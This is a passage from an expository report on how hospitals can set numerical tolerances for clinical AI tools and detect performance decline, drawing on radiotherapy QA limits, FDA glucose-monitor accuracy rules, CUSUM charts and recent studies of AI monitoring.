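If the committee demanded stronger proof for its most dangerous tool because suspending it is a serious step, the hospital would be slowest to stop the tool whose errors it most wants to avoid. Requiring significance at 1% instead of 5% would mean waiting for seven errors in 20 cases rather than five. If the error rate has doubled, a batch of 20 will contain five or more errors 37% of the time but seven or more only 9% of the time. Dangerous tools also often have few cases, which delays significance further.

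With a threshold of 1%, the hospital should have paused the tool as soon as it changed the scanner and restarted it only after testing, because the physicists already put the probability at 10% before anyone had checked a case. This is consistent with how hospitals treat other equipment, which they routinely test before returning it to use. But if the probability is still 1% on an ordinary day, the hospital has to add a safeguard that reduces L or conclude that it should not use the tool.

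Significance tests still help keep false alarms rare over many checks. A hospital can use them if it stops treating the 5% significance level as fixed and accepts more false alarms for tools whose undetected faults would do the most damage. The probability p is also partly a judgement, particularly after an event that the hospital has never experienced.

### Precedent in radiotherapy

Some fields of medicine have used numerical limits for years. Intensity-modulated radiotherapy (IMRT) varies the strength of the radiation across each beam to fit the dose to the tumour and spare nearby organs. Nobody can undo a wrong dose, so physicists commonly test each patient's plan before treatment. They deliver it to a phantom, a test object that holds radiation detectors, and compare the measured dose with the dose the planning computer calculated.

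The American Association of Physicists in Medicine asked its Task Group 218 (TG-218) to recommend limits for this test. The group's report, *Tolerance limits and methodologies for IMRT measurement-based verification QA* (Miften, Olch and colleagues, 2018), sets two levels. Roughly, a point passes if the measured and planned doses agree within 3%, or if the matching dose lies within 2 mm. The comparison leaves out areas that receive less than 10% of the reference dose.

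| | Tolerance limit | Action limit |
|---|---|---|
| Share of points that pass | At least 95% | At least 90% |
| Dose error measured with an ion chamber | Within 2% | Within 3% |

Results within the tolerance limit reflect only the normal random variation of the process. If a result falls outside it, the physicist should look for a cause, ideally before the problem reaches the action limit, but can decide whether anything needs to change. If a result falls below the action limit, the physicist has to find out where the failing points lie. The plan may still be acceptable if they lie where the difference has no clinical relevance, but the clinic should not use it if they are spread through the tumour or a critical organ at doses that matter.

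Miften and colleagues recommend considering tighter tolerances for stereotactic treatments, which aim high doses at small targets in a few sessions. But they give no separate pass rates for these treatments, so even this well-developed system has no specific number for some of its highest-risk cases. They also warn that tolerances tighter than the clinical need waste effort. Ideally the limits would differ by organ. For example, they suggest that a 3% dose error might be the limit in a tumour while 10% is acceptable in some muscle. A phantom has no organs, so physicists use general limits instead.

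The 95% and 90% figures come from published test results and the group's clinical experience. No trial established that patients do worse below 90%, and Miften and colleagues acknowledge that breaching a locally defined limit does not necessarily cause harm.

They also describe how a clinic can calculate its own limits from about 20 measurements taken while its process is stable. The calculation uses the average, the spread and the distance from a perfect score. In one of their examples, the plans averaged 96.7%, which gave a tolerance limit of 91.6% and an action limit of 88.7%. In the other, the average was 95.9% but the spread was about twice as large, and this less consistent process received looser limits of 86.2% and 84.1%.

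The same would happen to a hospital that based its AI tolerances only on how much a tool's results had varied in the past. Such limits can show that a tool has changed, but not how much change is dangerous. Miften and colleagues therefore tell clinics to improve the process if their own action limits are significantly below 90%.

A tolerance limit also needs a precise definition of the quantity it limits. Miften and colleagues gave several vendors the same clinical plan and measurement. With the 3% and 2 mm criteria, five vendors' programs produced pass rates from 94.5% to 96.5%, so the plan would have met the 95% tolerance limit with four programs and missed it with the fifth.

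### Precedent in glucose monitoring

Continuous glucose monitors use a sensor to estimate blood sugar throughout the day, and people with diabetes may adjust their insulin based on the readings. FDA's *Classification of the Integrated Continuous Glucose Monitoring System* (2022) sets accuracy requirements that a manufacturer must meet in a clinical study of adults. The requirements depend on the monitor's reading, in milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL).

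| Monitor's reading | Close to the laboratory value | Share that must be close | Not grossly wrong | Share that must not be grossly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 70 | Within 15 mg/dL | Over 85% | Within 40 mg/dL | Over 98% |
| 70 to 180 | Within 15% | Over 70% | Within 40% | Over 99% |
| Above 180 | Within 15% | Over 80% | Within 40% | Over 99% |

Over the whole measuring range, more than 87% of readings must also fall within 20% of the laboratory value. The requirement is strictest for low readings, where a mistake can quickly become dangerous because severe low blood sugar can cause seizures and loss of consciousness. A larger share of these readings must be close to the laboratory value, although the permitted error is no narrower in relative terms. For a laboratory value of 60 mg/dL, the permitted error of 15 mg/dL is 25%.

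The monitor may never show less than 70 when the laboratory value is above 180, or more than 180 when the laboratory value is below 70. Either error could lead someone to treat the opposite problem from the one they have.

These limits depend more on how serious a wrong reading is than on who acts on it. FDA applies the regulation both to monitors that can feed automated insulin dosing systems and, in a separate listing, to monitors that are not intended for such systems and whose users control their own treatment.

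The percentages in the table apply to the lower end of a statistical confidence range. If the readings were independent, a manufacturer with 100 low readings would need about 92 close ones to show that the true share exceeds 85%. With 1,000 low readings, it would need about 870. Uncertainty makes the device less likely to meet the threshold, and the manufacturer can reduce it by collecting more data. If a hospital waits for statistical significance before it pauses an AI tool, uncertainty instead makes the tool more likely to stay in use.

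*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) takes a similar approach to AI that decides whether to silence a heart-rhythm alarm, keep it or pass it to a person. Most of these alarms are false, but silencing a real one can delay the recognition of a dangerous rhythm. From 5,037 expert-labelled alarms, the paper calculates an upper bound on how often the AI would silence an alarm unsafely. When the data can't support the chosen limit, it estimates how many more labelled alarms are needed. The analysis is retrospective, but a hospital could ask any vendor that claims a low error rate for the same calculations.

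### What carries over to AI

Hospitals can borrow the two-level structure from radiotherapy, with one limit that prompts an investigation and another that normally stops use. They can also set separate limits for different ranges, as the glucose rules do. Separate limits would suit FFR-CT, which agrees with the pressure wire much less often just below the cut-off than at high values. With a single limit for all values, good results in one range would hide a serious decline in another. Hospitals could also name errors that require an investigation after a single occurrence, such as a software value above 0.90 in an artery where the wire measures 0.70 or less.

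The numbers don't carry over to clinical AI. A 95% pass rate on a phantom has no connection to a 95% sensitivity in patients. A physicist can compare a plan with a direct measurement before the patient is treated, but a cardiology department gets a wire measurement only for some of the patients who go on to catheterisation, and it may never learn whether the software was right about the patients it cleared. The glucose limits apply to a manufacturer's study before sale, in which every reading has a laboratory value to match. They were not meant as triggers for a hospital monitoring a product in use.

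In radiotherapy, clinics use AI to outline tumours and organs on scans, and researchers often grade an outline by its Dice score, which measures how much it overlaps with an expert's. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in radiation oncology* (Zhu, Gou and colleagues, 2026) warns that this score can miss clinically meaningful errors, since even a small deviation may change the dose to an organ. An outline could overlap almost perfectly with the expert's and still be wrong along the edge beside the spinal cord. A stricter limit on the Dice score would do little to catch such errors. The paper suggests measures that include the effect on dose, along with mandatory physician review for high-risk anatomy and low-confidence outlines.

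### ClinGuard's thresholds

An AI system that sets its thresholds by risk exists, at least as a prototype. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes software that supervises a language-model assistant as it coordinates care, for example by arranging a patient's move from hospital to a nursing facility. ClinGuard checks each action the assistant proposes against the hospital's rules before it is carried out. It can approve the action, return it for revision, block it or refer it to a person.

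Some checks depend on facts that ClinGuard infers from clinical notes, and it gives each inference a confidence value between 0 and 1. If the value is below the cutoff, which is 0.9 by default, the software treats the fact as unknown and cannot approve the action on that basis. Wu and colleagues expect a cutoff of 0.95 or more for irreversible or high-acuity actions, such as medication updates, and allow lower cutoffs for routine administrative drafts. ClinGuard also sets tighter limits on drift for higher-risk work, blocks it more readily and assigns it a more senior reviewer.

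These cutoffs apply to individual cases, whereas a tolerance applies to performance over time, but the pausing formula can show what the cutoffs imply about the relative harm of errors and needless referrals. If the confidence values are well calibrated, a cutoff of 0.9 means asking a person whenever the chance of error exceeds 10%, which is right if acting on a wrong inference is nine times as bad as a needless referral. A cutoff of 0.95 implies that it is 19 times as bad. Moving from the default to the minimum for irreversible actions therefore implies that a mistake is only about twice as bad when the action is irreversible, which seems low for some irreversible harms.

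Wu and colleagues describe 0.9 as a conservative starting point and say that nobody has yet calibrated the thresholds on a hospital's own data. They propose running the software silently on a few hundred cases per workflow and unit, a number they do not claim to have validated. Clinicians who did not design the workflow then judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff, and the workflow's owner weighs the needless referrals against the misses. If staff override the software too often, the threshold is tested silently again and may be loosened. This guards against alert fatigue, but frequent overrides can also mean that the clinicians are wrong.

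The tests so far cover only engineering. Wu and colleagues found that the checks took up less than 1% of the total time in the main load test. They also inserted five kinds of fault, such as an invented policy number or a task falsely marked as complete, into each of 300 proposals, 200 based on synthetic patients and 100 on de-identified hospital records. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of the faults in the synthetic set and 87.4% in the hospital set. It caught at least 99% of four kinds but did much worse on the fifth, missing prerequisites, largely because the original proposals already lacked the required document.

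Those results don't show whether 0.95 is a better cutoff than 0.9. Wu and colleagues derived the faults from the checks that ClinGuard performs, so a high catch rate is unsurprising. ClinGuard approved none of the 674 transactions they analysed for the load test, partly because the records lacked necessary forms, so it is unknown how often it would block sound proposals in practice. The tests involved no patients. The authors work at Duke University or worked with the project there. Duke plans a trial across its discharge units, and three of the authors are inventors on a pending patent application covering the methods.

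### Whether the numbers are arbitrary

A reader could object that somebody simply chose all these numbers. H, C and L express how much a hospital minds different outcomes, and r and s are often guesses. In the FFR-CT example, if r could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 and s anywhere from 0.02 to 0.10, the tolerance ranges from about 0.3 to 5 percentage points. A policy that sets the tolerance at 0.5 points would suggest more precision than the hospital has, and staff might trust that number more than the guesses behind it.

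The usual reply is that a hospital without a written tolerance still has one. It is however much decline the staff on duty accept before somebody complains, and it may change with the shift or with how much the department likes the tool. Leaving the number unwritten hides the choice from people who might disagree with it.

The hospital can also use the harm formula to calculate how much harm a proposed limit would allow. If a department proposes to act only when the FFR-CT error rate has risen by 5 points, then with 400 patients, r at 0.5 and s at 0.10, it would be accepting one extra seriously harmed patient every year. Colleagues can object to the limit if they find this unacceptable, or propose another value for s if they think 0.10 is too pessimistic. The hospital can rule out some limits even when the inputs are very uncertain. For example, a rise of 10 points would exceed the target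 of 0.1 harms a year under every combination in the range above.

The reply justifies writing a number down, but it doesn't show that any particular number is right. People may also treat everything just inside a limit as safe. Miften and colleagues therefore ask physicists to review the pattern of failing points in every plan that scores below 100%, including plans that pass. A department could also choose a generous limit to protect a tool it likes. In Wu and colleagues' design, staff can adjust a threshold only within a range declared beforehand, and a safety and operations board must approve the change. The software records the value, the cases used to choose it, the reasons, the approver and the date of the last recalibration.

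A hospital could keep the same kind of record for FFR-CT without special software. Its committee might record that it set the limit at 2.5 percentage points, accepted one extra serious harm in ten years, and assumed that 1 in 50 uncaught errors would cause serious harm. If the hospital's own cases later suggest 1 in 10, anyone reading the entry can see that the limit should fall to 0.5 percentage points.

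## Detecting that a tool has left its tolerance

Once a hospital has written down a tool's limits, it needs evidence that the tool is still within them. Patient outcomes are the most direct evidence, but they usually arrive last, and some are never known. Other signals come sooner but are less closely related to whether the tool is right.

### Signals from fastest to slowest

| Signal | Example | When staff have it | What it can miss |
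|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Share of heart CT scans with blurring or unfamiliar scanner settings | The same day | Faults in the software itself |
| Output rates | Share of FFR-CT results at or below 0.80 | Days to weeks | Extra false positives and extra misses that cancel out |
| Clinician overrides | Share of positive results that cardiologists decide not to act on | Days to weeks | Errors that clinicians cannot see or have stopped looking for |
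| Near misses | A surgeon notices a wrong instrument position before cutting | Days, if someone reports it | Errors that nobody caught or reported |
| Confirmed accuracy | Pressure-wire readings in patients with positive results | Weeks to months | Errors in patients who never have the test |
| Patient outcomes | Heart attacks after a negative result | Months to years | Rare harms, and harms with several possible causes |

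Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried input checks, output rates and clinician agreement on two commercial chest X-ray tools at two NHS trusts. They used old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the results. At least one author is affiliated with Newton's Tree, the company whose monitoring platform the study tested.

For the input check, a separate image model reduced each X-ray to a set of numbers, and the platform flagged X-rays whose numbers were far from the rest. At one trust it flagged 78 of 898, and about 90% of those had an image problem, most often poor positioning. The flags are useful for quality control, but their number is not evidence of drift, because Luis and colleagues derived the threshold from the same X-rays, in a way that flags just under a tenth of them whatever their quality. To detect drift,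 a hospital would have to set the threshold using X-rays from an earlier period and check whether a larger share of later ones exceed it.

The platform also tracked how often each tool reported each finding, adjusted for patients' age and sex, and it raised four alarms. Some of the four may be chance, because each chart had about a 5% chance of a false alarm and Luis and colleagues did not correct for the number of charts. They reported input and output results for only one trust, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and they extracted the other trust's data too late.

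Tracking output rates alongside PPV helps to distinguish a change in the software from a change in the patients. In the earlier table of 1,000 hypothetical narrowings, PPV fell from 77% to 55% and the number of positives fell from 460 to 320 when fewer of the narrowings restricted flow. If the patients stay the same but specificity drops from 82% to 70%, PPV falls to 66% and the number of positives rises to 532. When PPV falls, a rise in positives therefore suggests a change in the software or the scanner, while a fall in positives suggests a change in the patients.

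Overrides are harder to interpret. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over ten sessions. Agreement didn't change at one trust. At the other, it rose from about 70% at the start to 83% by the tenth session, according to their fitted model. The readers may have learned when the AI was reliable, or they may have stopped checking it. Luis and colleagues couldn't tell which because they had no confirmed diagnoses in this part of the study. A sudden rise in overrides is a good reason to look at recent cases, but a fall doesn't show that the tool is still within its tolerance.

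### Testing a proposed trigger for coronary CT

Ardic and Dinc give an example of a numerical trigger for FFR-CT. A hospital might accept a PPV between 0.75 and 0.85, based on validation before adoption. It might then open a formal investigation if the PPV fell below 0.72 over at least 50 consecutive cases or over two follow-up cycles. They don't calculate how often a drop this large would happen by chance.

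Suppose the 50 cases are positive results that cardiologists have since checked with a pressure wire. A PPV below 0.72 means that 35 or fewer were correct, because 36 out of 50 is exactly 0.72. If the true PPV is still 0.80 and the results are independent, the number of correct results follows a binomial distribution:

P(35 or fewer correct) = sum, for k from 0 to 35, of C(50, k) × 0.80^k × 0.20^(50 − k) = 0.061

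C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose k results from 50. The probability of exactly 35 correct results is 3.0%, of 34 it is 1.6% and of 33 it is 0.8%. Including the probabilities of 32 or fewer brings the total to 6.1%, which is the chance of a false alarm in one window. The chance of at least one false alarm in twelve separate windows is 1 − 0.939^12, or 53%. The same method works for other true values.

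| True PPV | Trigger fires in one window of 50 | Trigger fires at least once in twelve windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.5% | 6% |
| 0.80 | 6% | 53% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 97% |
| 0.70 | 55% | Over 99.9% |

In the earlier study of selective FFR-CT, 100 of 375 patients went on to angiography. At that rate, a hospital that tests 400 patients a year would collect at most about 107 checked results annually, so twelve windows would take more than five years. One false alarm in that time is tolerable if the response is to review recent cases, but much less so if the response is to suspend the tool.

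The trigger's larger weakness is that it misses a real fall in PPV to 0.70 in 45% of windows. On average, it would need about 90 checked results, or ten months, to detect the fall. During that time, about 27 patients would have an unnecessary catheterisation instead of 18. The trigger would also prompt an investigation in a quarter of windows for a tool with a true PPV of 0.75, even though that is within the accepted range.

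These figures depend on how the hospital applies the rule. If staff recalculate the PPV of the latest 50 results after every new case, they check many overlapping windows and will get more false alarms. Errors may also cluster, for example when a scanner is badly set up for a week, which makes extreme windows more common than the binomial formula predicts.

The alternative condition, two follow-up cycles, is risky without a minimum number of cases. Ardic and Dinc suggest monthly reviews for routine monitoring, and this hospital would have about nine checked results a month. If the true PPV is 0.80, six or fewer of nine will be correct in 26% of months, and the chance of two such months in a row at some point in a year is 48%. Ardic and Dinc recommend minimum sample sizes elsewhere in their article, and this condition needs one too.

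They also describe a more serious trigger. If PPV falls below 0.70 and differs significantly from the baseline, the tool may need recalibration or limited retraining. They count the difference as significant if the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, does not coincide with the previous estimate. If this means that the interval must exclude a baseline of 0.80, an exact calculation requires 33 or fewer correct results out of 50. A result that low would occur only 1.4% of the time if PPV were still 0.80, but the test would catch a true fall to 0.70 only 32% of the time.

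The wording could also mean that the new interval must not overlap the old one. Under that reading, a hospital whose baseline came from 100 results would have to wait until only about 28 of 50 were correct, a PPV of 56%. A hospital that copies this trigger should write down which meaning it intends.

### Cumulative sum charts

Separate windows waste information. If the last ten results in one window include seven errors but the window as a whole does not reach the trigger, the next window starts again from nothing. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart avoids this by updating a running score after every case:

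S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + W)

S(t) is the score after case t and starts at zero. W is the step for that case. It depends on two error rates that the hospital chooses: p0, the rate when the tool is working normally, and p1, the rate the hospital wants to detect. W is ln(p1/p0) after an error and ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)) after a correct result. Each step measures how much more likely the result is at p1 than at p0.

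For FFR-CT positives, PPVs of 0.80 and 0.70 correspond to error rates of 0.20 and 0.30. Each error therefore adds ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.405, and each correct result adds ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.134. The table shows ten invented results.

| Case | Result | Score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | 0 |
| 2 | Error | 0.41 |
| 3 | Correct | 0.27 |
| 4 | Correct | 0.14 |
| 5 | Error | 0.54 |
| 6 | Error | 0.95 |
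| 7 | Correct | 0.82 |
| 8 | Error | 1.22 |
| 9 | Correct | 1.09 |
| 10 | Error | 1.49 |

The score can't fall below zero, so a long run of good results can't offset a later decline. Staff investigate when the score reaches an alarm limit, then reset it to zero. The last time the score was at zero suggests when the decline began, so staff can check whether anything changed around then, such as the scanner or the software version.

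A higher limit means fewer false alarms but slower detection. An error adds about three times as much as a correct result takes away, so a hospital could keep a simplified chart on paper, adding 3 points for an error and subtracting 1 for a correct result. Fifteen points on this chart equal about 2.0 on the original scale. The average waiting times below come from solving the equations for the simplified chart.

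| Rule | Average cases between false alarms (error rate 0.20) | Average cases to detection (error rate 0.30) |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm at 15 points | 228 | 47 |
| Alarm at 23 points | 905 | 84 |
| Alarm at 30 points | 2,648 | 118 |
| Separate windows of 50, alarm at 15 errors | 824 | 90 |

The last row shows the trigger from Ardic and Dinc, assuming that the decline begins at the start of a window. A chart with a limit of 23 points does slightly better on both measures. Its advantage is greater when a tool fails badly. If the error rate jumps to 0.50, the chart reaches 23 points after about 23 cases on average, while staff who use windows have to wait for the fiftieth. No limit gives both fast detection and few false alarms. With 107 checked results a year, the 15-point limit detects the fall in about five months but gives a false alarm roughly every two years.

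Hospitals have long used these charts for other purposes. Sibanda and Sibanda (2007), in *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring*, designed one to detect a 50% rise in the odds that a newborn would have a low Apgar score, a quick rating of a baby's condition after birth. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, built charts for 45 surgeons in Lyon from records of 10,974 operations. They set the limits by simulation so that each chart would detect a doubling of the surgeon's rate of major adverse events.

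Cordier and colleagues gave each patient a separate expected risk, so that operating on sicker patients doesn't by itself make a surgeon set off alarms. The same adjustment would help with FFR-CT, because borderline positive results are more often wrong. If every case has an expected error rate of 0.20, a month with many borderline results will push up the score even though the software is unchanged. The hospital could instead give borderline results a higher p0 and clearly positive results a lower one.

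Cordier and colleagues also worry that surgeons will find the score hard to read. They plot observed events minus expected events, and use the CUSUM only to highlight periods when something probably changed. In the ten results above, staff would see five errors where they expected two, which is easier to discuss in a meeting than a score of 1.49.

### When the harm is rare

Counting works tolerably well for false positives, which are fairly common. It works badly for the serious errors that justify a tight tolerance. In the previous section, one FFR-CT example had a tolerance of 0.5 percentage points. Suppose serious errors normally occur in 2.0% of cases, and the hospital wants to detect a rise to 2.5%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. The number of cases it needs is approximately:

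n = [(1.645 × √(p0 × (1 − p0)) + 0.842 × √(p1 × (1 − p1))) / (p1 − p0)]²

Detecting a rise from a normal rate of 2% (p0 = 0.020) to 2.5% (p1 = 0.025) takes about 5,200 cases (n). At 400 cases a year, that is 13 years, much longer than the hospital is likely to keep the same software version. Detecting a doubling from 2% to 4% takes about 390 cases, or one year. Both figures assume that the hospital knows the normal rate exactly. If it has to estimate that rate from its own earlier cases, detecting the smaller rise takes about 10,900 cases before the change and as many again afterwards.

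If a hospital sees no events in n cases, the true event rate could still be as high as about 3/n. This limit comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the highest event rate that would still give a 5% chance of seeing no events in n cases. A surgical team that completes 50 navigated sinus operations without an injury can therefore only say that the injury rate is probably below 6%.

Hospitals can partly avoid the problem by responding to single events. If a certain injury should occur once in 20 years when the tool works normally, the chance of at least one in any given year is about 5%. A single case is therefore fairly strong evidence that the tool is not working normally, roughly what a conventional significance test requires. Single-event triggers suit errors that are both severe and easy to recognise, such as a navigation display that shows the instrument outside the skull while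 the surgeon can see it in the nose.

Near misses provide more data, especially if staff measure them rather than only count them. Suppose surgeons touch a known landmark at the start of every operation and record how far from it the display shows the instrument. The error normally averages 1.5 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.6 mm. If the average rises to 2.0 mm, nine operations are enough for an 80% chance of detecting the change at the same 5% level. Detecting it by counting injuries would take years and require patients to be hurt.

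FFR-CT can be monitored in a similar way, because the software and the wire both produce a ratio. If the differences between the two ratios have a standard deviation of 0.07, also an invented figure, about 34 pairs would reveal a shift of 0.03 in the average difference. A hospital that records only "correct" or "wrong" loses most of this information. A shift in the average gives staff a reason to investigate while the number of patients harmed is still small, though it doesn't measure that number.

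Hospitals can also pool their cases. Thirteen hospitals with 400 cases a year each would collect 5,200 a year. Luis and colleagues show one practical way to share data. Their platform processes images inside each hospital and sends out only summaries. But they tested only indirect signals, and to detect serious errors from pooled cases, every hospital would have to define and confirm errors in the same way.

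Pooling also makes a fault at one hospital harder to see. A rise from 2.0% to 2.5% across 13 equally busy hospitals could mean that all of them have worsened slightly, or that one has gone from 2.0% to 8.5% after buying a new scanner, so the group needs a chart for each hospital as well as the pooled one. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* stresses that hospitals treat different numbers of patients in the same period. This affects how they set their limits. With the 15-point limit above, a hospital with 107 checked results a year has a false alarm about every two years, but one with 1,000 has a false alarm about every three months.

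### Outcomes that are missing or that treatment has changed

All these methods assume that the hospital learns whether the tool was right. With FFR-CT, it mostly learns this for positive results, because patients with negative results seldom have angiography.

This can greatly distort the software's apparent performance. Suppose doctors use a wire to check every positive result in the table of 1,000 narrowings, but only a random 5% of the negatives. They would see 352 true positives, 108 false positives, about 2 missed narrowings and about 25 correct negatives. From these cases alone, sensitivity would appear to be 99% instead of 88%, and specificity 19% instead of 82%. PPV stays at 77%, which is the main reason to use it for monitoring, but it doesn't measure the misses.

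If the hospital checked a random 5% of negatives, it could correct the figures by counting each checked negative 20 times. But the patients who have angiography after a negative result are usually those whose symptoms worry their doctors, so they are not a random sample. The hospital also can't send healthy-looking patients for an invasive test to monitor its software. It could instead offer a random sample a non-invasive test, ask a second reader to review their scans, or search its records for people who return with a heart attack. El Arab and colleagues describe a system studied by Thomas and colleagues (2023) that used second readings and tracked patients who came back.

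Even PPV can mislead if some positive results are never checked with a wire measurement. When a narrowing looks severe on the angiogram, a cardiologist may place a stent without measuring first. Those patients are probably the clearest true positives, so a PPV based only on wire measurements will be too low. If cardiologists start using the wire less often in obvious cases, the measured PPV will fall even though the software hasn't changed.

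Treatment causes a different distortion, because it can prevent the outcome that the tool predicted. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 30% risk of a heart attack without treatment. Doctors treat all of them, which halves the risk, and 15 have a heart attack instead of 30. The model now appears to overestimate risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it to predict 15%, doctors may stop treating similar patients, and 30 in every 100 will have a heart attack. El Arab and colleagues cite work by Kim and colleagues (2025) showing that this feedback can make a successful model appear to worsen, and that monitoring that accounts for it can prevent harmful retraining.

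A hospital can avoid this distortion by comparing the tool's output with a measurement taken before treatment. For FFR-CT, this is the pressure-wire reading before the stent rather than heart attacks afterwards. The hospital can also run a new tool silently, hiding its output from clinicians so that they can't act on it. El Arab and colleagues report that Kwong and colleagues (2022) used silent running to find a marked deterioration in their model's performance before it had affected any patient. Silent running is much harder to justify for a tool that already helps patients.

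### Small groups of patients

A tool's average performance can stay within tolerance while the tool fails one group badly. Suppose a tenth of the patients with positive FFR-CT results have heavily calcified arteries, and a new scanner reduces PPV in this group from 0.80 to 0.50. The overall PPV falls only to 0.77, still within the range Ardic and Dinc would accept. In a study reviewed by El Arab and colleagues, Kore and colleagues (2024) found clinically meaningful data drift without an obvious change in overall performance.

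Monitoring each group separately is slow because the groups are small. The hospital with 107 checked results a year would have about 11 from patients with heavy calcification, so it would take more than four years to fill one window of 50. Monitoring more groups also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the hospital applied the 50-case trigger to ten separate groups, each with a true PPV of 0.80, the chance of at least one false alarm across their first windows would be 47%.

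It is better to choose a few groups in advance, based on how the tool is likely to fail. For FFR-CT, Ardic and Dinc recommend separating results by scanner manufacturer and scanning protocol. Heavy calcification is another sensible choice because it affects the images. Tracking measured differences from the wire also makes it possible to detect a shift with fewer cases. For a very small group, routine monitoring may never be sensitive enough. The hospital then has to test the tool deliberately on such patients' scans when something changes, or stop relying on it for them.

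### Watching a tool with other models

Another way to check a tool without confirmed diagnoses is to compare it with other AI models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this at Stanford University for software that looks for bleeding in the brain, as reading-list software does. They trained five models with different designs on 18,370 scans from a public dataset, then counted how many of the five agreed with the tool on each new scan. This method also requires no access to the inside of a commercial product.

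They tested the method by monitoring an FDA-cleared product and an open-source model on 2,919 scans with known diagnoses. The results for the FDA-cleared product follow.

| | Product correct | Product wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one model disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The five monitoring models unanimously agreed with the product in 138 of the 592 scans it got wrong (23%). Fang and colleagues emphasise that these shared errors made up only 4% of all scans. However, the published breakdown matches the number of patients with bleeding only if 117 of the shared errors were missed bleeds. In those cases, a radiologist would have seen six models agree that there was no bleed. Fang and colleagues acknowledge this risk of false confidence, and found that the shared errors mostly involved very subtle bleeds or features that resemble bleeding.

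The models can share blind spots because they learned the same task from similar images, so agreement between them is much weaker evidence than agreement with an independent test. Disagreement is more useful because it flags doubtful scans. Fang and colleagues advised a closer look when the product reported a bleed and at most two of the five models agreed. They estimate that this would improve accuracy among positive results by 4.7% where 30% of patients have a bleed and by 38% where only 5% do, with false alarms in fewer than 1% of cases.

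They advised a closer look at negative results only when all five models disagreed with the product. When 30% of patients had a bleed, the estimated gain in accuracy was 3.4%, and 1.1% of cases were false alarms. When 5% had one, the estimated gain fell to 0.41%, and 1.4% of cases were false alarms. Their later policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), concludes that false alarms often outweigh the improvement when bleeding is uncommon.

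That conclusion relies on weighting a needless second look and a missed brain bleed about equally. The figures imply three or four needless reviews for each error corrected. Under the pausing formula in the previous section, these reviews are worthwhile if a missed bleed is more than about four times as harmful as an extra look at a scan. It surely is, unless the extra work delays other urgent patients or radiologists start to ignore the warnings.

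All the estimates assume that radiologists correct every flagged error. No radiologist used the monitor while treating patients, so the study doesn't show whether they would. Fang and colleagues suggest that a hospital could also track agreement over days or months to detect drift, but they did not test this. The policy brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and racial group. The method is harder to apply to FFR-CT because it would require several other models and enough pressure-wire readings to train them.

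### Whether monitoring should be a formal test

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, argue that current monitoring is too sporadic and informal. They want hospitals to treat it as a series of hypothesis tests with stated error rates. Under their proposal, a hospital first tests whether its data have changed since it adopted the tool. The change may be in the patients or images, in how common the disease is, or in how the inputs relate to the disease. If the hospital finds a change, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than an agreed amount, τ:

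H0: M0 − M1 ≤ τ

H1: M0 − M1 > τ

M0 is the tool's performance before it went live, and M1 is its performance now. The default assumption, H0, is that any decline is within tolerance, and the hospital rejects it only if the data contradict it strongly enough. Dolin and colleagues also describe a simpler test of whether current performance is below a fixed minimum.

The main benefit of fixed rules is that the hospital has to state its tolerance, its false-alarm rate and its chance of missing a real decline before it looks at the results. The trigger from Ardic and Dinc includes only the tolerance, so the other two had to be calculated separately. Fixed rules are also easier to audit, and they make it harder for a department to explain away bad results from a tool it likes.

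But a valid test can still often miss a substandard tool. Suppose a hospital tests whether PPV is below 0.75, using 50 checked results and a 5% false-alarm rate. It would need at least 19 errors to reject the default assumption (H0). If the true PPV were 0.70, it would see that many only 14% of the time. Dolin and colleagues' decision rule accepts H0 whenever the test isn't significant, so the hospital would usually conclude that the substandard tool was acceptable.

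The hospital could instead assume that the tool's PPV is below 0.75 until the data show otherwise, much as the glucose-monitor rules do. The tool would then need at least 43 correct results out of 50 to pass. A tool with a true PPV of 0.80 would pass only 19% of the time, so the hospital would keep suspending a good tool. With 50 cases, the result of a formal test depends more on the default assumption than on the data.

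Dolin and colleagues treat the scarcity of confirmed diagnoses as an open problem. They suggest using substitutes that arrive sooner, such as laboratory results or early readmissions, although these can also become less reliable over time. They also suggest choosing which cases to confirm instead of confirming them at random. For FFR-CT, the hospital might ask experts to review the scans on which the software is most likely to be wrong. Staff would then need to allow for this selection when they calculate the overall error rate.

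Dolin and colleagues also consider Bayesian methods, which start with an estimate of how likely a change is and update it as results arrive. They object that reliable starting estimates are rarely available in medicine, and that these methods show when a change happened but not where. The first objection is reasonable in an ordinary week but weaker after a known event such as a scanner replacement, when physicists can make a rough estimate. The decision to pause the tool also depends on the probability of a change, which a Bayesian method provides. A hospital could use formal tests for routine monitoring and an explicit estimate after known changes. The proposal is a position paper, and they did not test in a hospital whether their framework detects faults sooner than current practice.

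Gradual decline is hard to detect with any of these methods, and Dolin and colleagues list it among the unsolved problems. If PPV falls by one percentage point every quarter, it drops from 0.80 to 0.70 in two and a half years, but a department that compares each quarter with the previous one will see only a fall of about one point each time, which is well within normal variation. The hospital should compare current results with those from when it accepted the tool, and change that baseline only after someone has explained why performance changed.

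## Matching corrective action to the trigger

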